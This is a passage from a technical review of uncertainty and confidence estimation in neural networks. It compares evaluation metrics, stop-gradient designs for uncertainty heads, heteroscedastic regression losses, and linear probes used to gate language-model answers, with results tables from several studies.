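*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that common ways of scoring confidence can favour a method that damages the classifier. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 predictions and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.8. A new training method adds 10 errors, all with lower confidence than any correct prediction. AUROC rises to about 0.9, although the classifier makes twice as many errors. The incentive to become predictable therefore reappears in the evaluation instead of the training loss, because researchers who choose methods by AUROC may select the ones that produce easy-to-detect errors.

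This problem doesn't affect the comparison between ConfidNet and the top probability, because both are computed for the same predictions of the same frozen classifier, but it does affect comparisons with methods that change the classifier. For those, Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance thresholds. AURC rises if a method adds errors, even easily detected ones. They measured it for a wide range of methods. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks on test data similar to the training data, and lower is better.

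| Dataset | Top probability | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 62.3 | 143 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 8.19 | 8.30 | 9.71 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 10.1 | 5.04 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.22 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 7.27 |

ConfidNet did better than the top probability on three of the six datasets, with a large gain on CAMELYON, but was more than twice as bad on iWildCam. The joint method did better only on CIFAR-10. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beats softmax probabilities across a realistic range of failures.

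Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet detects errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with different units disabled. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using AUROC. But the averaging made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the better AURC on both datasets when they used the top averaged probability as the confidence. However, their version of dropout ran the network 50 times for each image.

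More recent evidence suggests that a frozen classifier's features add little information beyond its top probability. Shin and Kim compared the top probability with 18 other scores that don't require retraining the classifier, many of them based on distances between features. They averaged each score's AUROC over 77 kinds of altered or unusual ImageNet images. For two of the three networks they report in detail, none of the 18 beat the top probability, and for the third the best one beat it by only 0.0002.

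Shin and Kim's explanation is that training a classifier already concentrates the information that separates the classes into its output. The top probability doesn't measure how unusual an image's remaining features are for the predicted class. Combining the two raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network with the weakest baseline, but only from 0.854 to 0.855 for the ViT. Shin and Kim did not compare these scores with ConfidNet, and a trained network could find patterns that distances miss. But it would have to learn them from the classifier's errors, which become rarer as classifiers improve.

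## A stop-gradient between an image model and its uncertainty head

ConfidNet prevents confidence training from changing the classifier by training the classifier first and then freezing it. A stop-gradient between the backbone and the confidence head does the same while both are training. Kirchhof and colleagues used a stop-gradient for loss prediction, in which a small head predicts the model's task loss on each input. The predicted loss measures uncertainty, so a high value means low confidence.

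### Forecasting a model's own loss

Yoo and Kweon designed a head that predicts the task loss on an image without the correct answer, which is needed to calculate the loss. The head takes features from several depths of the network, averages each set over the image and combines them into one number. For a classifier trained with log loss, its training target carries the same information as ConfidNet's, because log loss is minus the logarithm of the true class probability. The photograph with probabilities of 0.87 for "heron" and 0.12 for "stork" has a loss of about 0.14 if the bird is a heron and 2.1 if it is a stork. Loss prediction also works for tasks without classes, and Yoo and Kweon used it for locating body parts in photographs of people.

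Their first attempt minimised the squared difference between the forecast and the loss, and it worked poorly. The task loss shrinks as the network learns, and they concluded that the head was following this overall decline instead of learning which images were harder. They switched to a ranking loss, which compares two images at a time. If image A has a higher task loss than image B, the ranking loss is

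max(0, m − (forecast for A − forecast for B))

where m is a margin, which they set to 1. Forecasts of 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B are in the right order but only 0.3 apart, so the ranking loss is 0.7. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. On CIFAR-10, the head eventually put 91% of pairs of test images in the right order, compared with about 75% for body parts and 70% for detecting objects.

The ranking loss also happens to block the gradient's route through the target. The true losses only determine which forecast should be higher, and that order, like a 0-or-1 target, provides no useful gradient. The gradient can still flow through the features, although Yoo and Kweon blocked that route partway through some of their runs.

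### What the first stop-gradient removed

The version that Kirchhof and colleagues started from used the squared difference, with a stop-gradient on the target. Let ℓ be the task loss on an image and u the head's forecast. Without any stop-gradient, the joint loss with λ = 1 is ℓ + (u − ℓ)², and its gradient with respect to the backbone's weights is

(1 − 2(u − ℓ)) × ∇ℓ + 2(u − ℓ) × ∇u

where ∇ℓ and ∇u are the gradients of the task loss and the forecast. If the forecast is more than 0.5 above the actual loss, the factor in front of ∇ℓ is negative, and this term pushes the task loss up. In the earlier example, with a forecast of 1.2 and a loss of 0.4, the factor is −0.6.

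With the stop-gradient on the target, the gradient becomes

∇ℓ + 2(u − ℓ) × ∇u

The task loss now gets its normal gradient on every image, but the second term still sends a gradient into the backbone. When the forecast is too high, this gradient changes the backbone's features so that the head produces a lower forecast. That also changes the classifier's predictions, and the second term doesn't account for the effect on the actual loss. It can therefore make the classifier worse, although it doesn't reward doing so.

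### Two heads pulling on one backbone

*Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) describes the comparison in which the damage first showed up, a test of eleven uncertainty methods on two kinds of backbone. The comparison scored the features by Recall@1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour in feature space belongs to the same class. It scored uncertainty by R-AUROC, the chance that an image with a wrong nearest neighbour gets a higher uncertainty than an image with a right one. Neither measure needs the classifier's own classes, so both also work on datasets the model never trained on.

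For 15 of the 22 approaches, doing better on one measure meant doing worse on the other. The loss for one method, MCInfoNCE, is lowest when both the features and the uncertainties are at their best, so its objective contains no trade-off. Even so, the gradients from the two parts of the loss interfered with each other in the backbone. On one backbone, the gradient for the features was orders of magnitude stronger, and the uncertainty estimates got worse.

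Kirchhof and colleagues found a similar conflict in loss prediction when they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet. As training went on, the shared backbone deteriorated, and both classification and uncertainty estimation got worse. The existing implementation stopped training early, at about epoch 12 in their run, which limits the damage but rules out long training on large datasets.

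The second stop-gradient, between the features and the uncertainty head, let the backbone continue to train, but only on the task loss. Both heads now trained stably, and the uncertainty estimates were best at the end of the run. Kirchhof also tried PCGrad, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another, but it did not work in preliminary experiments.

### What the cut gained

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the features and uncertainties on photographs of birds, cars and products for sale that they had not used for training. Recall@1 was 0.065 ± 0.012 higher than with the original form of loss prediction, and R-AUROC was 0.021 ± 0.030 higher. The figure after ± is the distance from the median of five runs to the furthest run. The improvement in retrieval is clear, but the change in uncertainty quality is smaller than its spread. So removing the uncertainty head's influence on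 the backbone did not make its estimates measurably worse.

Besides changing the path of the gradient in this comparison, Kirchhof and colleagues kept the pretrained backbone frozen, replaced the squared difference with a ranking loss and dropped early stopping. The original method kept training its backbone on ImageNet, which might have made the features worse at matching birds and cars even without an uncertainty head. A run that fine-tuned the backbone for classification alone would show how much of the 0.065 comes from this extra training. The earlier fine-tuning runs are better evidence for the stop-gradient because the backbone kept training in both.

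A bigger head doesn't seem to get more out of features trained for classification. With a frozen ViT, the standard head had an R-AUROC of 0.608, a larger one 0.606 and a smaller one 0.611, all within the variation between runs. The head also adds little to what the classifier's output already contains. Kirchhof and colleagues compared it with the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads probability over many classes. The head did better on seven of twelve new datasets and worse on the other five. The table shows R-AUROC for the training dataset and five of the new ones.

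| Dataset | Uncertainty head | Entropy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (used for training) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CUB 200 (birds) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| CARS 196 (cars) | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

This fits Shin and Kim's finding that a frozen classifier's features add little information beyond its top probability. But the head is much smaller than the classification layer that must be kept to compute the entropy. That layer has 17 million weights for some 21,000 classes, most of which are irrelevant to a user's task.

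The head can still be useful. On a dataset of pet photographs, 22.8% of nearest-neighbour searches returned an animal of the wrong breed. Refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries in each class lowered this to 19.6%, and removing the most uncertain 10% of images from the database as well lowered it to 16.3%.

The forecasts mostly reflect ambiguity in the image. They rise when an image is blurred, noisy or partly covered, and they tend to be higher for images that human annotators found ambiguous. They were barely better than chance at distinguishing new datasets from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.503. Because of the ranking loss, the forecasts also have no fixed scale, so developers who want a probability of being correct have to fit a post-hoc calibrator for their own task.

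### From 18 days to two and a half hours

Once the uncertainty head cannot affect the backbone, the backbone does not have to run again each time the head trains. Kirchhof and colleagues passed the images through the frozen backbone once, including the random crops and flips for every epoch, and stored the resulting features. The head takes only these features as input. Its target is a loss that can be computed from the features and the labels, because the classification layer can turn the features into predictions.

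With the largest backbone, training the head on about 92 million image samples took 2 hours and 26 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 18 days for the standard implementation. The shorter time excludes the first pass through the backbone, but developers can reuse the stored features to train any number of heads.

At this point the method closely resembles the first stage of ConfidNet, with a different target. Kirchhof calls the stop-gradient functionally the same as training in stages. Unlike staged training, it lets developers train everything in a single run, and it continues to protect the backbone if someone later fine-tunes the whole model with both heads.

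When the backbone and the uncertainty head train in a single run, gradient clipping can still link them slightly. Many training programs shrink the whole update when the combined gradient of all the weights is too large, so a large gradient in the uncertainty head could shrink the backbone's update as well. This might slow the classifier's learning, but it does not reward predictable errors, because the task loss alone still determines the direction of the backbone's gradient. Freezing the backbone removes this link too.

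### Interference or predictable errors

The fine-tuning runs show that a stop-gradient can remove interference without measurably harming the uncertainty estimates. They do not show that the backbone had been learning to make its errors predictable, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, the target already had a stop-gradient, so the confidence loss sent no gradient to the classifier through the classifier's own errors. Second, the uncertainty estimates got worse along with the classifier, whereas more predictable errors should have improved them.

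A direct test would compare the errors of two classifiers, one trained with the second stop-gradient and one without. For each classifier, researchers would train a separate network, with its own backbone, to forecast from the image alone whether the classifier will label it correctly. They would then measure the AUROC of these forecasts on new images, at epochs where the two classifiers are equally accurate. If joint training had made errors more predictable, the separate network would forecast them better for the classifier trained without the stop-gradient. If the problem was only interference, that classifier would need more training to reach the same accuracy, or would never reach it, but its errors would be no easier to forecast. The classifier's own uncertainty head is less suitable for this test because more informative features could improve its forecasts even if the errors stayed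 the same.

Another test would train the head on meaningless targets by assigning each image the task loss of a different image chosen at random. The head's gradient would still disturb the backbone, but it could not push the classifier toward errors that are easy to predict. If this gradient were scaled to the same average size as the one from the real targets and the classifier deteriorated just as much, interference would be enough to explain the damage.

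### The same cut with a different kind of head

Newer evidence shows that a second head can interfere severely with a model even when that head has nothing to do with confidence. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) trained a model that processes an image in four glimpses, each sharp only around one point. A policy head uses the model's memory of earlier glimpses to give each of 4,096 locations a probability of being the next point. Reinforcement learning rewards each choice according to how much the new glimpse reduces the task loss. A stop-gradient normally keeps this training signal out of the backbone and the memory.

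Removing the stop-gradient lowered performance on all four datasets. ImageNet and C-MNIST are classification tasks, and in C-MNIST the model has to find a digit among letters. ADE20K and COCO-Stuff require a label for every pixel and are scored by mIoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. The last two columns show attempts to repair the model without restoring the stop-gradient.

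| Dataset | With stop-gradient | Without | Without, small policy head | Without, policy kept varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 61.6% | 25.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| C-MNIST, accuracy | 99.3% | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.3% |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 24.3 | 18.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
| COCO-Stuff, mIoU | 24.9 | 17.9 | 24.1 | 23.5 |

Poor choices of where to look explain little of this. The first glimpse is always at the centre of the image, whatever the policy head has learned. After that glimpse alone, the ImageNet model was right 21.4% of the time without the stop-gradient and 52.1% with it, so the damage was mostly in the features or the memory. Hassler and colleagues also gave the locations each policy chose to another model, trained on random locations and then frozen. On three of the datasets, the policy trained without the stop-gradient helped this model about as much as the one trained with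 it.

The two gradients did not oppose each other either. The median cosine of the angle between them was between −0.064 and 0.004, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Ma and colleagues define conflict as a negative inner product, so this case would barely count as conflict, and PCGrad would have little to remove.

The policy gradient was notably uneven in size. Without the stop-gradient, the policy head soon became almost certain about where to look. When the model samples the likely location, the gradient is close to zero, but when it samples an unlikely one, the gradient can be very large. Fewer than 1.5% of the samples accounted for between a third and just over half of the total. In some batches the policy gradient in the backbone and memory was more than ten times as large as the task gradient, and in many others it was negligible.

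Giving the policy loss a smaller weight did not solve the problem. On ADE20K, Hassler and colleagues reduced the weight from 0.1 to 0.01. The model stayed within about one point of the stop-gradient version for eight epochs, but by epoch 32 it scored 11.5 compared with 17.4. The optimiser, AdamW, scales each parameter's step relative to the usual size of its gradient. Because the policy head receives no other gradient, it learned about as fast as before and became just as certain. This was a single run on one dataset, and a much smaller weight would eventually act like a stop-gradient. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a small loss weight to protect a shared backbone.

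The two repairs in the table kept the policy from becoming so certain. One replaced the policy head with a single layer of 129 weights, and the other added a term to the loss that kept the choice of locations varied. Both let a steady policy gradient into the backbone, often a larger one than before, yet they recovered all or nearly all of the lost accuracy on ImageNet and most of the loss on the two pixel-labelling tasks. Hassler and colleagues infer that the policy gradient may not be harmful in itself, and that the severe drop is associated with the gradient arriving in rare, large bursts. An uncertainty head trained on squared differences does not sample its outputs, so its gradient need not arrive in such bursts. Hassler and colleagues kept the stop-gradient as their default because it did about as well as either repair, or better, and needed no tuning for each dataset.

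## Regression networks that predict their own error variance

A regression network predicts a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Many of these networks output both the prediction, called the mean μ, and a variance σ², which estimates the prediction's expected squared error. If errors follow a bell curve, the two outputs give a confidence that the true value lies within any chosen distance of the prediction. For a distance of 1, that confidence is 68% when σ = 1 and 8% when σ = 10. A loss-prediction head has its own term in the joint loss, but in these networks a single loss trains both outputs, and the variance directly affects how the mean learns.

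### The Gaussian log loss

For an input whose true value is y, the loss is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Up to a constant, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted bell curve gives to y. The first term penalises a large σ², and the second penalises errors, but less so when σ² is large. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. If a prediction is off by 3, the loss is 4.5 at σ² = 1, 1.6 at σ² = 9 and 2.3 at σ² = 100. Training can therefore cut the loss from 4.5 to 1.6 by raising σ² from 1 to 9, without improving the prediction.

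Only the second term contains μ. The derivative of (y − μ)² with respect to μ is 2(μ − y), so the gradient for the mean is

(μ − y) / σ²

If the true value is 10 and the network predicts 7, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is −3 when the predicted variance σ² is 1 and −0.03 when σ² is 100. Errors therefore correct the mean much less at points where the network predicts high variance. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) calls this effect "optimization laziness".

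The weighting makes sense for noisy measurements, which carry little information about the true mean. But σ² covers every error the network makes, including errors it could still learn to avoid. Once the predicted variances match the squared errors, a prediction that is off by 0.1 has σ² = 0.01 and a gradient of size 10, while one that is off by 3 has σ² = 9 and a gradient of size 0.33. The worse prediction gets a thirtieth as much gradient as the better one, whereas with an ordinary squared-error loss it would get 30 times as much.

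### Trading one error for another

Let v be the expected squared error on an input. If the network predicts the variance correctly, so that σ² = v, the expected loss is ½ log v + ½. This increases with v, so making a single prediction worse never lowers the expected loss, though it can with an overweighted Brier score.

However, a network can lower its log loss by making one prediction worse in order to improve another. Suppose a small network cannot fit two inputs well at once. It can have a squared error of 1 on both, or 0.01 on one and 25 on the other. The average squared error is 1 in the first case and about 12.5 in the second, but the average log loss is 0.50 in the first and 0.15 in the second. If the network had to use the same variance for both inputs, the second option would have a higher log loss than the first, at 1.76. The log loss therefore favours the less accurate option only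 because the network can predict which input will have the large error, which gives the network an incentive to make its errors predictable.

This choice does not arise for a network with enough capacity, because its loss is lowest when μ is the true mean for every input, though training may not reach that minimum.

### A sine curve that training could not fit

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the failure in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies with the input.) They took 1,000 points along 12 periods of a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the wave in about 100,000 updates, but the same network trained on the Gaussian log loss had not fitted it after 10 million. None of the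 other optimiser settings they tried brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

The network first learned roughly a straight line through the wave and predicted a variance that matched the remaining error. Errors above and below the line balanced out, so training did little to bend it into a curve. When the network began to fit the left end of the wave, the predicted variance there shrank and those points gained weight, which further reduced the influence of the other points. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often training samples each point. The effective probability of sampling a badly fitted point fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

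A similar pattern appeared in networks trained to predict how an object moves when an agent pushes it. The log loss led the network to predict high variance for a fraction of the data instead of fitting it. The cases it failed to fit were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions.

### Weighting each point by its variance

The fix, called β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β), where β is between 0 and 1, and applies a stop-gradient to that factor. The gradient with respect to the mean μ then becomes (μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β).

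| β | Gradient for the mean | Signal at σ² = 100, compared with σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary log loss) | (μ − y) / σ² | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | (μ − y) / σ | 0.1 |
| 1 | μ − y | 1 |

At β = 1, the mean output gets the same gradient as under squared error. The variance output still learns, and its gradient is still zero when σ² equals the squared error. This requires the stop-gradient, because without it the loss at β = 1 would be ½σ² log σ² + ½(y − μ)², which is lowest at σ² = 0.37 whatever the error.

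However, the loss is no longer an exact likelihood, so developers who keep the version with the lowest loss could end up with a less accurate network. At β = 1, if two networks predict variances that match their squared errors, one with a squared error of 0.1 has a loss of −0.065, while one with a squared error of 0.01 has a higher loss of −0.018. Seitzer and colleagues therefore advise monitoring training with the original log loss.

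The table shows the root mean squared error on test data for three small public datasets and the two motion-prediction tasks. The motion-prediction errors are multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 6.08 | 5.61 | 5.55 | 4.96 |
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| Sliding object | 19.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
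| Robot arm | 1.63 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Reweighting usually helped, although it made predictions on the yacht dataset worse. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5 because it generally gave the best balance between accuracy and log loss. But training on squared error alone had the lowest error, or was statistically tied for it, on all 12 public datasets they tested. The same was true of β = 1 on nine of them.

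One reason for this gap at β = 1 is that the variance output's gradient still enters the shared features, even though the mean output gets the same gradient in both cases. Another may be that the researchers chose learning rates by log-likelihood, which improves with better variances as well as better means.

### Training the mean as if it were alone

*Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard by comparing a network with a mean-only version, which has no variance head and is trained on squared error. The full network is "faithful" if its mean predictions are, on average, at least as accurate as those of the mean-only version.

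Their method makes two changes to ordinary training. The first multiplies the mean's gradient by σ², which cancels the weighting and leaves μ − y. The second blocks the variance head's gradient from the shared features. Developers can implement both with the loss

½(y − μ)² + Gaussian log loss with stop-gradients on μ and on the features

The first term trains the backbone and the mean head, and the second trains only the variance head. If a network with the variance head and one without it start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, their backbones and mean heads get identical updates, so adding the variance head doesn't change the predictions or give the network an incentive to make its errors more predictable. Like β-NLL, this objective is not an exact likelihood.

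Stirn and colleagues also tested each change separately. The errors below are on held-out data, scaled so that always guessing the average would score about 1.

| Training | Weight on the mean's error | Variance gradient enters features | Naval | Energy | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 1 | no variance head | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.265 |
| Ordinary log loss | 1/σ² | yes | 0.533 | 0.193 | 0.315 |
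| Features blocked only | 1/σ² | no | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.294 |
| Weighting cancelled only | 1 | yes | 0.207 | 0.195 | 0.293 |
| β = 0.5 | 1/σ | yes | 0.159 | 0.182 | 0.269 |
| β = 1 | 1 | yes | 0.026 | 0.168 | 0.263 |
| Faithful | 1 | no | 0.025 | 0.160 | 0.265 |

Blocking the features does little while the weighting remains, because the variance still controls how much each point affects the training of the mean. Cancelling the weighting alone also leaves much of the damage on these datasets.

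β = 1 does much better than cancelling the weighting alone, although both give the mean output the same gradient and leave the features shared. They differ in the variance output's gradient, which β = 1 also multiplies by σ². If σ² is 0.01 and the squared error is 0.04, this gradient is −150 under the ordinary log loss and −1.5 with β = 1. The smaller gradient probably disturbs the shared features less. Hassler and colleagues similarly linked the damage in their vision model to rare, very large gradients from the second head.

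On all 11 public datasets, the faithful method had the lowest error or tied for it, while β = 0.5 did so on seven and β = 1 on six. It also had the best calibration or tied for it on eight, but that count overstates its advantage because Stirn and colleagues excluded any network that was significantly less accurate than the mean-only one. On the Boston housing data, the ordinary log loss gave a less accurate mean but better calibration and a better log-likelihood than the faithful method.

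The guarantee also means that a faithful network's mean can never be more accurate than the mean-only network's. When Stirn and colleagues predicted how well guide molecules direct a gene-silencing system, the network trained with β = 0.5 had an error of 0.272 on one dataset, while the mean-only and faithful networks both had 0.279. *Halo* (2026) also reports that estimating the variance, with β = 0.5 for bell-curve errors, can improve forecasts even for users who don't need the variance. Full separation rules out this possible improvement as well as the risk of a less accurate mean.

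### Features that leave out the noise

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 13 prediction targets with larger, more modern networks. They stopped training when the mean's error on held-out data was lowest, then rescaled each network's variances by one number fitted on the same data. They also tested a method that freezes a mean-only network and uses held-out data to fit small variance heads to several of its layers. The table shows the average absolute error and log loss for two of the tasks, predicting ages from photographs and predicting house prices in California. Lower is better for both measures.

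| Method | Age, error | Age, log loss | Housing, error | Housing, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only, one constant variance | 4.88 | 3.43 | 0.308 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary log loss | 4.86 | 3.37 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| β-NLL | 4.87 | 3.32 | 0.304 | 0.434 |
| Faithful | 4.88 | 3.60 | 0.303 | 0.494 |
| Variance heads on a frozen network | 4.88 | 3.25 | 0.308 | 0.519 |

The ordinary log loss did not harm the mean predictions on these two tasks, and it gave the most accurate housing predictions. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the failure that Seitzer and colleagues described. They suspect that stopping training at the best validation log loss, before the mean is fully trained, often causes the poor mean predictions that others attribute to the optimisation.

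The faithful method's variances gave a worse log loss than a single constant variance on the age task and several molecular properties. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that a backbone trained only for the mean may discard information about the noise. If one input determines the true mean and another determines only how noisy the measurements are, training for the mean does not require the backbone to retain information about the second. The heads on the frozen network partly avoid this problem because they also use earlier layers, which may retain more of that information. They also need little enough compute to be added to large pretrained models of molecules that would be impractical to retrain.

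*CAAL* (2026), a method for choosing which atmospheric data to label, only partly separates variance estimation from the training of the mean. It trains the mean on squared error and puts a stop-gradient on μ in the variance loss, but that loss still updates the shared features, with a weight of 0.1. The features can then retain information about noise, but the mean is no longer guaranteed to learn as it would without the variance loss.

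### Variances fitted to training errors

Separating the gradients does not stop a network from being overconfident. A large network can fit its training values, noise included, so closely that its training errors approach zero, which makes its predicted variances approach zero too. Before Jordahn and colleagues rescaled the variances, the log loss on the age task was 27.4 for ordinary training and 104 for the faithful method.

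Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, tested cross-fitting as a remedy on simulated data, where a network had to infer 200 hidden quantities from 200 measurements. Cross-fitting splits the training data into ten parts and trains each mean network on nine of them. A separate variance network then trains on the mean networks' errors on the parts left out. The calibration ratio below is the average of the squared error divided by the predicted variance. It should be 1, and a higher value means overconfidence.

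| Training | Calibration ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 1.095 | 0.234 |
| β = 1 | 1.082 | 0.233 |
| Stop-gradient on the mean | 1.090 | 0.235 |
| Separate networks, training errors | 1.150 | 0.212 |
| Separate networks, held-out errors | 0.993 | 0.212 |

The third method still let the variance gradient into the shared features, so it is not a full test of the faithful approach. The fourth separated the networks completely and was the most overconfident, because the variance network was trained on the mean networks' errors on their own training data. Fitting one scaling factor to the ordinary network's variances on new data brought its ratio to 1.002, but could not improve its mean predictions.

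Cross-fitting takes a lot of compute. This version trained 30 mean networks, three for each split, as well as the variance network. Its advantage also depended on the size of the problem. With 50 hidden quantities instead of 200, Regier found that cross-fitting did slightly worse than ordinary training.

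## Probes and separate classifiers on frozen language models

Developers can train a language model, freeze it, and then fit a confidence estimator to its answers, as ConfidNet does for image classifiers. A language model has no direct counterpart to a classifier's top probability. It gives each token a probability, but a correct answer can have a low total probability simply because there are many ways to word it. The estimator therefore learns from the model's own answers, each labelled right or wrong.

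### A probe, a second model or an adapter

The smallest estimator is a linear probe. Every layer of a language model computes a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that plays the same role as an image classifier's features. The probe multiplies each number in one token's hidden state by a fitted weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability. Because the model has already computed the hidden state, running the probe takes very little extra computation.

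A separate classifier is a second language model, fine-tuned to take the question and the answer as text and output the probability that the answer is right. Fine-tuning can change all its weights, so it can learn features the first model lacks. It also works when developers have no access to the first model's hidden states, as with many models sold through an online service. However, developers have to train, store and run another model, which may be as large as the first.

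An adapter is a small set of weights added to a frozen model. A common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W:

adapted weights = W + BA

LoRA trains two small matrices, A and B, and leaves the model's weight matrix W unchanged. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they add 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train an uncertainty estimator in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*.

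With an adapter, the same network can answer questions and estimate its confidence in the answers. The model writes its answer with the adapter off. Developers then switch the adapter on and ask whether the answer is correct, and the model writes "yes" or "0.8" as ordinary text. The adapter weights trained to produce this confidence were not used to write the answer, so confidence written as text can be as separate from the predictor as a probe's output.

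This separation depends on switching the adapter off for the answer, which leaves the original weights intact. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the Nous Research forum, objects that Kapoor and colleagues' training disrupts the model's original tuning, but that would matter only if the adapted model also wrote the answers. The separation takes some extra computation, because the adapted model usually has to process the question and answer again.

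All three estimators, used this way, leave the predictor unchanged, so training them does not push it to become predictable. Its answers can still change if developers use the scores to choose among them. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) trained a probe to score individual reasoning steps and had the model continue from the highest-scoring ones.

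### Early work on P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of confidence. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is true. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", estimates whether the model can answer the question, without reference to any particular answer.

Kadavath et al. trained P(IK) with a value head, an extra output independent of the next-token scores, and read its estimate at the final token of the text. They also tried training the model to write a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped this version would adapt well to new kinds of question when given a few examples, but they saw no major gains in early experiments, so they continued with the value head.

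Training a separate output can also change the rest of the model. According to the Nous Research post, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model along with the head, which might change the model's answers. Developers can avoid this by using the original model to write the answers, but they then have to run two full models, as with a separate classifier.

### A probe that decides which answers to check

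Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a linear probe as a gate, which lets a system act on answers whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the others to a person. The frozen model was the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The probe had 2,305 parameters, one weight for each of the 2,304 numbers in the hidden state plus a constant.

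The probe reads the final layer at the last token of the answer. Each token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so this is the only position with access to the whole question and answer. Alves and Vermeersch first rescale each number in the hidden state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data. If z is the result, the confidence is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

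where w contains the 2,304 weights and b is the constant.

Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer appears in a given passage. The rest, about 1.5% of the test questions, came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A program marked a SQuAD answer correct if it contained a reference answer without being much longer, or if the two shared enough words. It marked a TruthfulQA answer correct if the closest of several listed options was correct.

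The loss for an answer with label y (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and confidence c was

−a × y × ln(c) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − c)

where a is the ratio of wrong answers to right ones in the training data. About 75% of the answers were right, so a was about 1/3. This stops the right answers from dominating training, but the loss is no longer a proper scoring rule. It is lowest when the odds implied by the confidence are a third of the true odds. For an answer with a 75% chance of being right, the true odds are 3 to 1, so the best report is 1 to 1, or 0.5.

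The probe was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.22. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.006. Temperature scaling could not have fully fixed the problem, because it leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged. The underconfidence came partly from the weighting and partly from a difference between SQuAD's training and test sets. The test questions list more acceptable answers, so the program marked more of the test answers correct.

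Alves and Vermeersch compared the probe with several other scores. The text classifier in the table is a random forest trained on the same labels as the probe, with numerical summaries of the passage, question and answer as input. Laya is a model built to answer questions such as "Is the answer given correct?" with a probability. The last two rows are Gemma's own scores, which it produced either by grading its finished answer in a separate step or by writing a confidence along with the answer. The ECE figures are from before Platt scaling, and "accepted" is the share of answers a gate can let through while keeping those answers 95% accurate.

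| Score | AUROC | ECE | Accepted | AUROC, new datasets | Accepted, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% | 0.82 | 20.7% |
| Text classifier | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Average token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.2% | 0.68 | 0.0% |
| Gemma as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.0% |
| Gemma's written confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.60 | 0.0% |

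Before scaling, the probe had a worse ECE than Gemma's written confidence but was far more useful. The written confidence took only eight values across more than 10,000 answers, mostly close to the model's overall accuracy, so no threshold could pick out a reliable group. After Platt scaling, every score had an ECE of 0.02 or less, and the scores differed mainly in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

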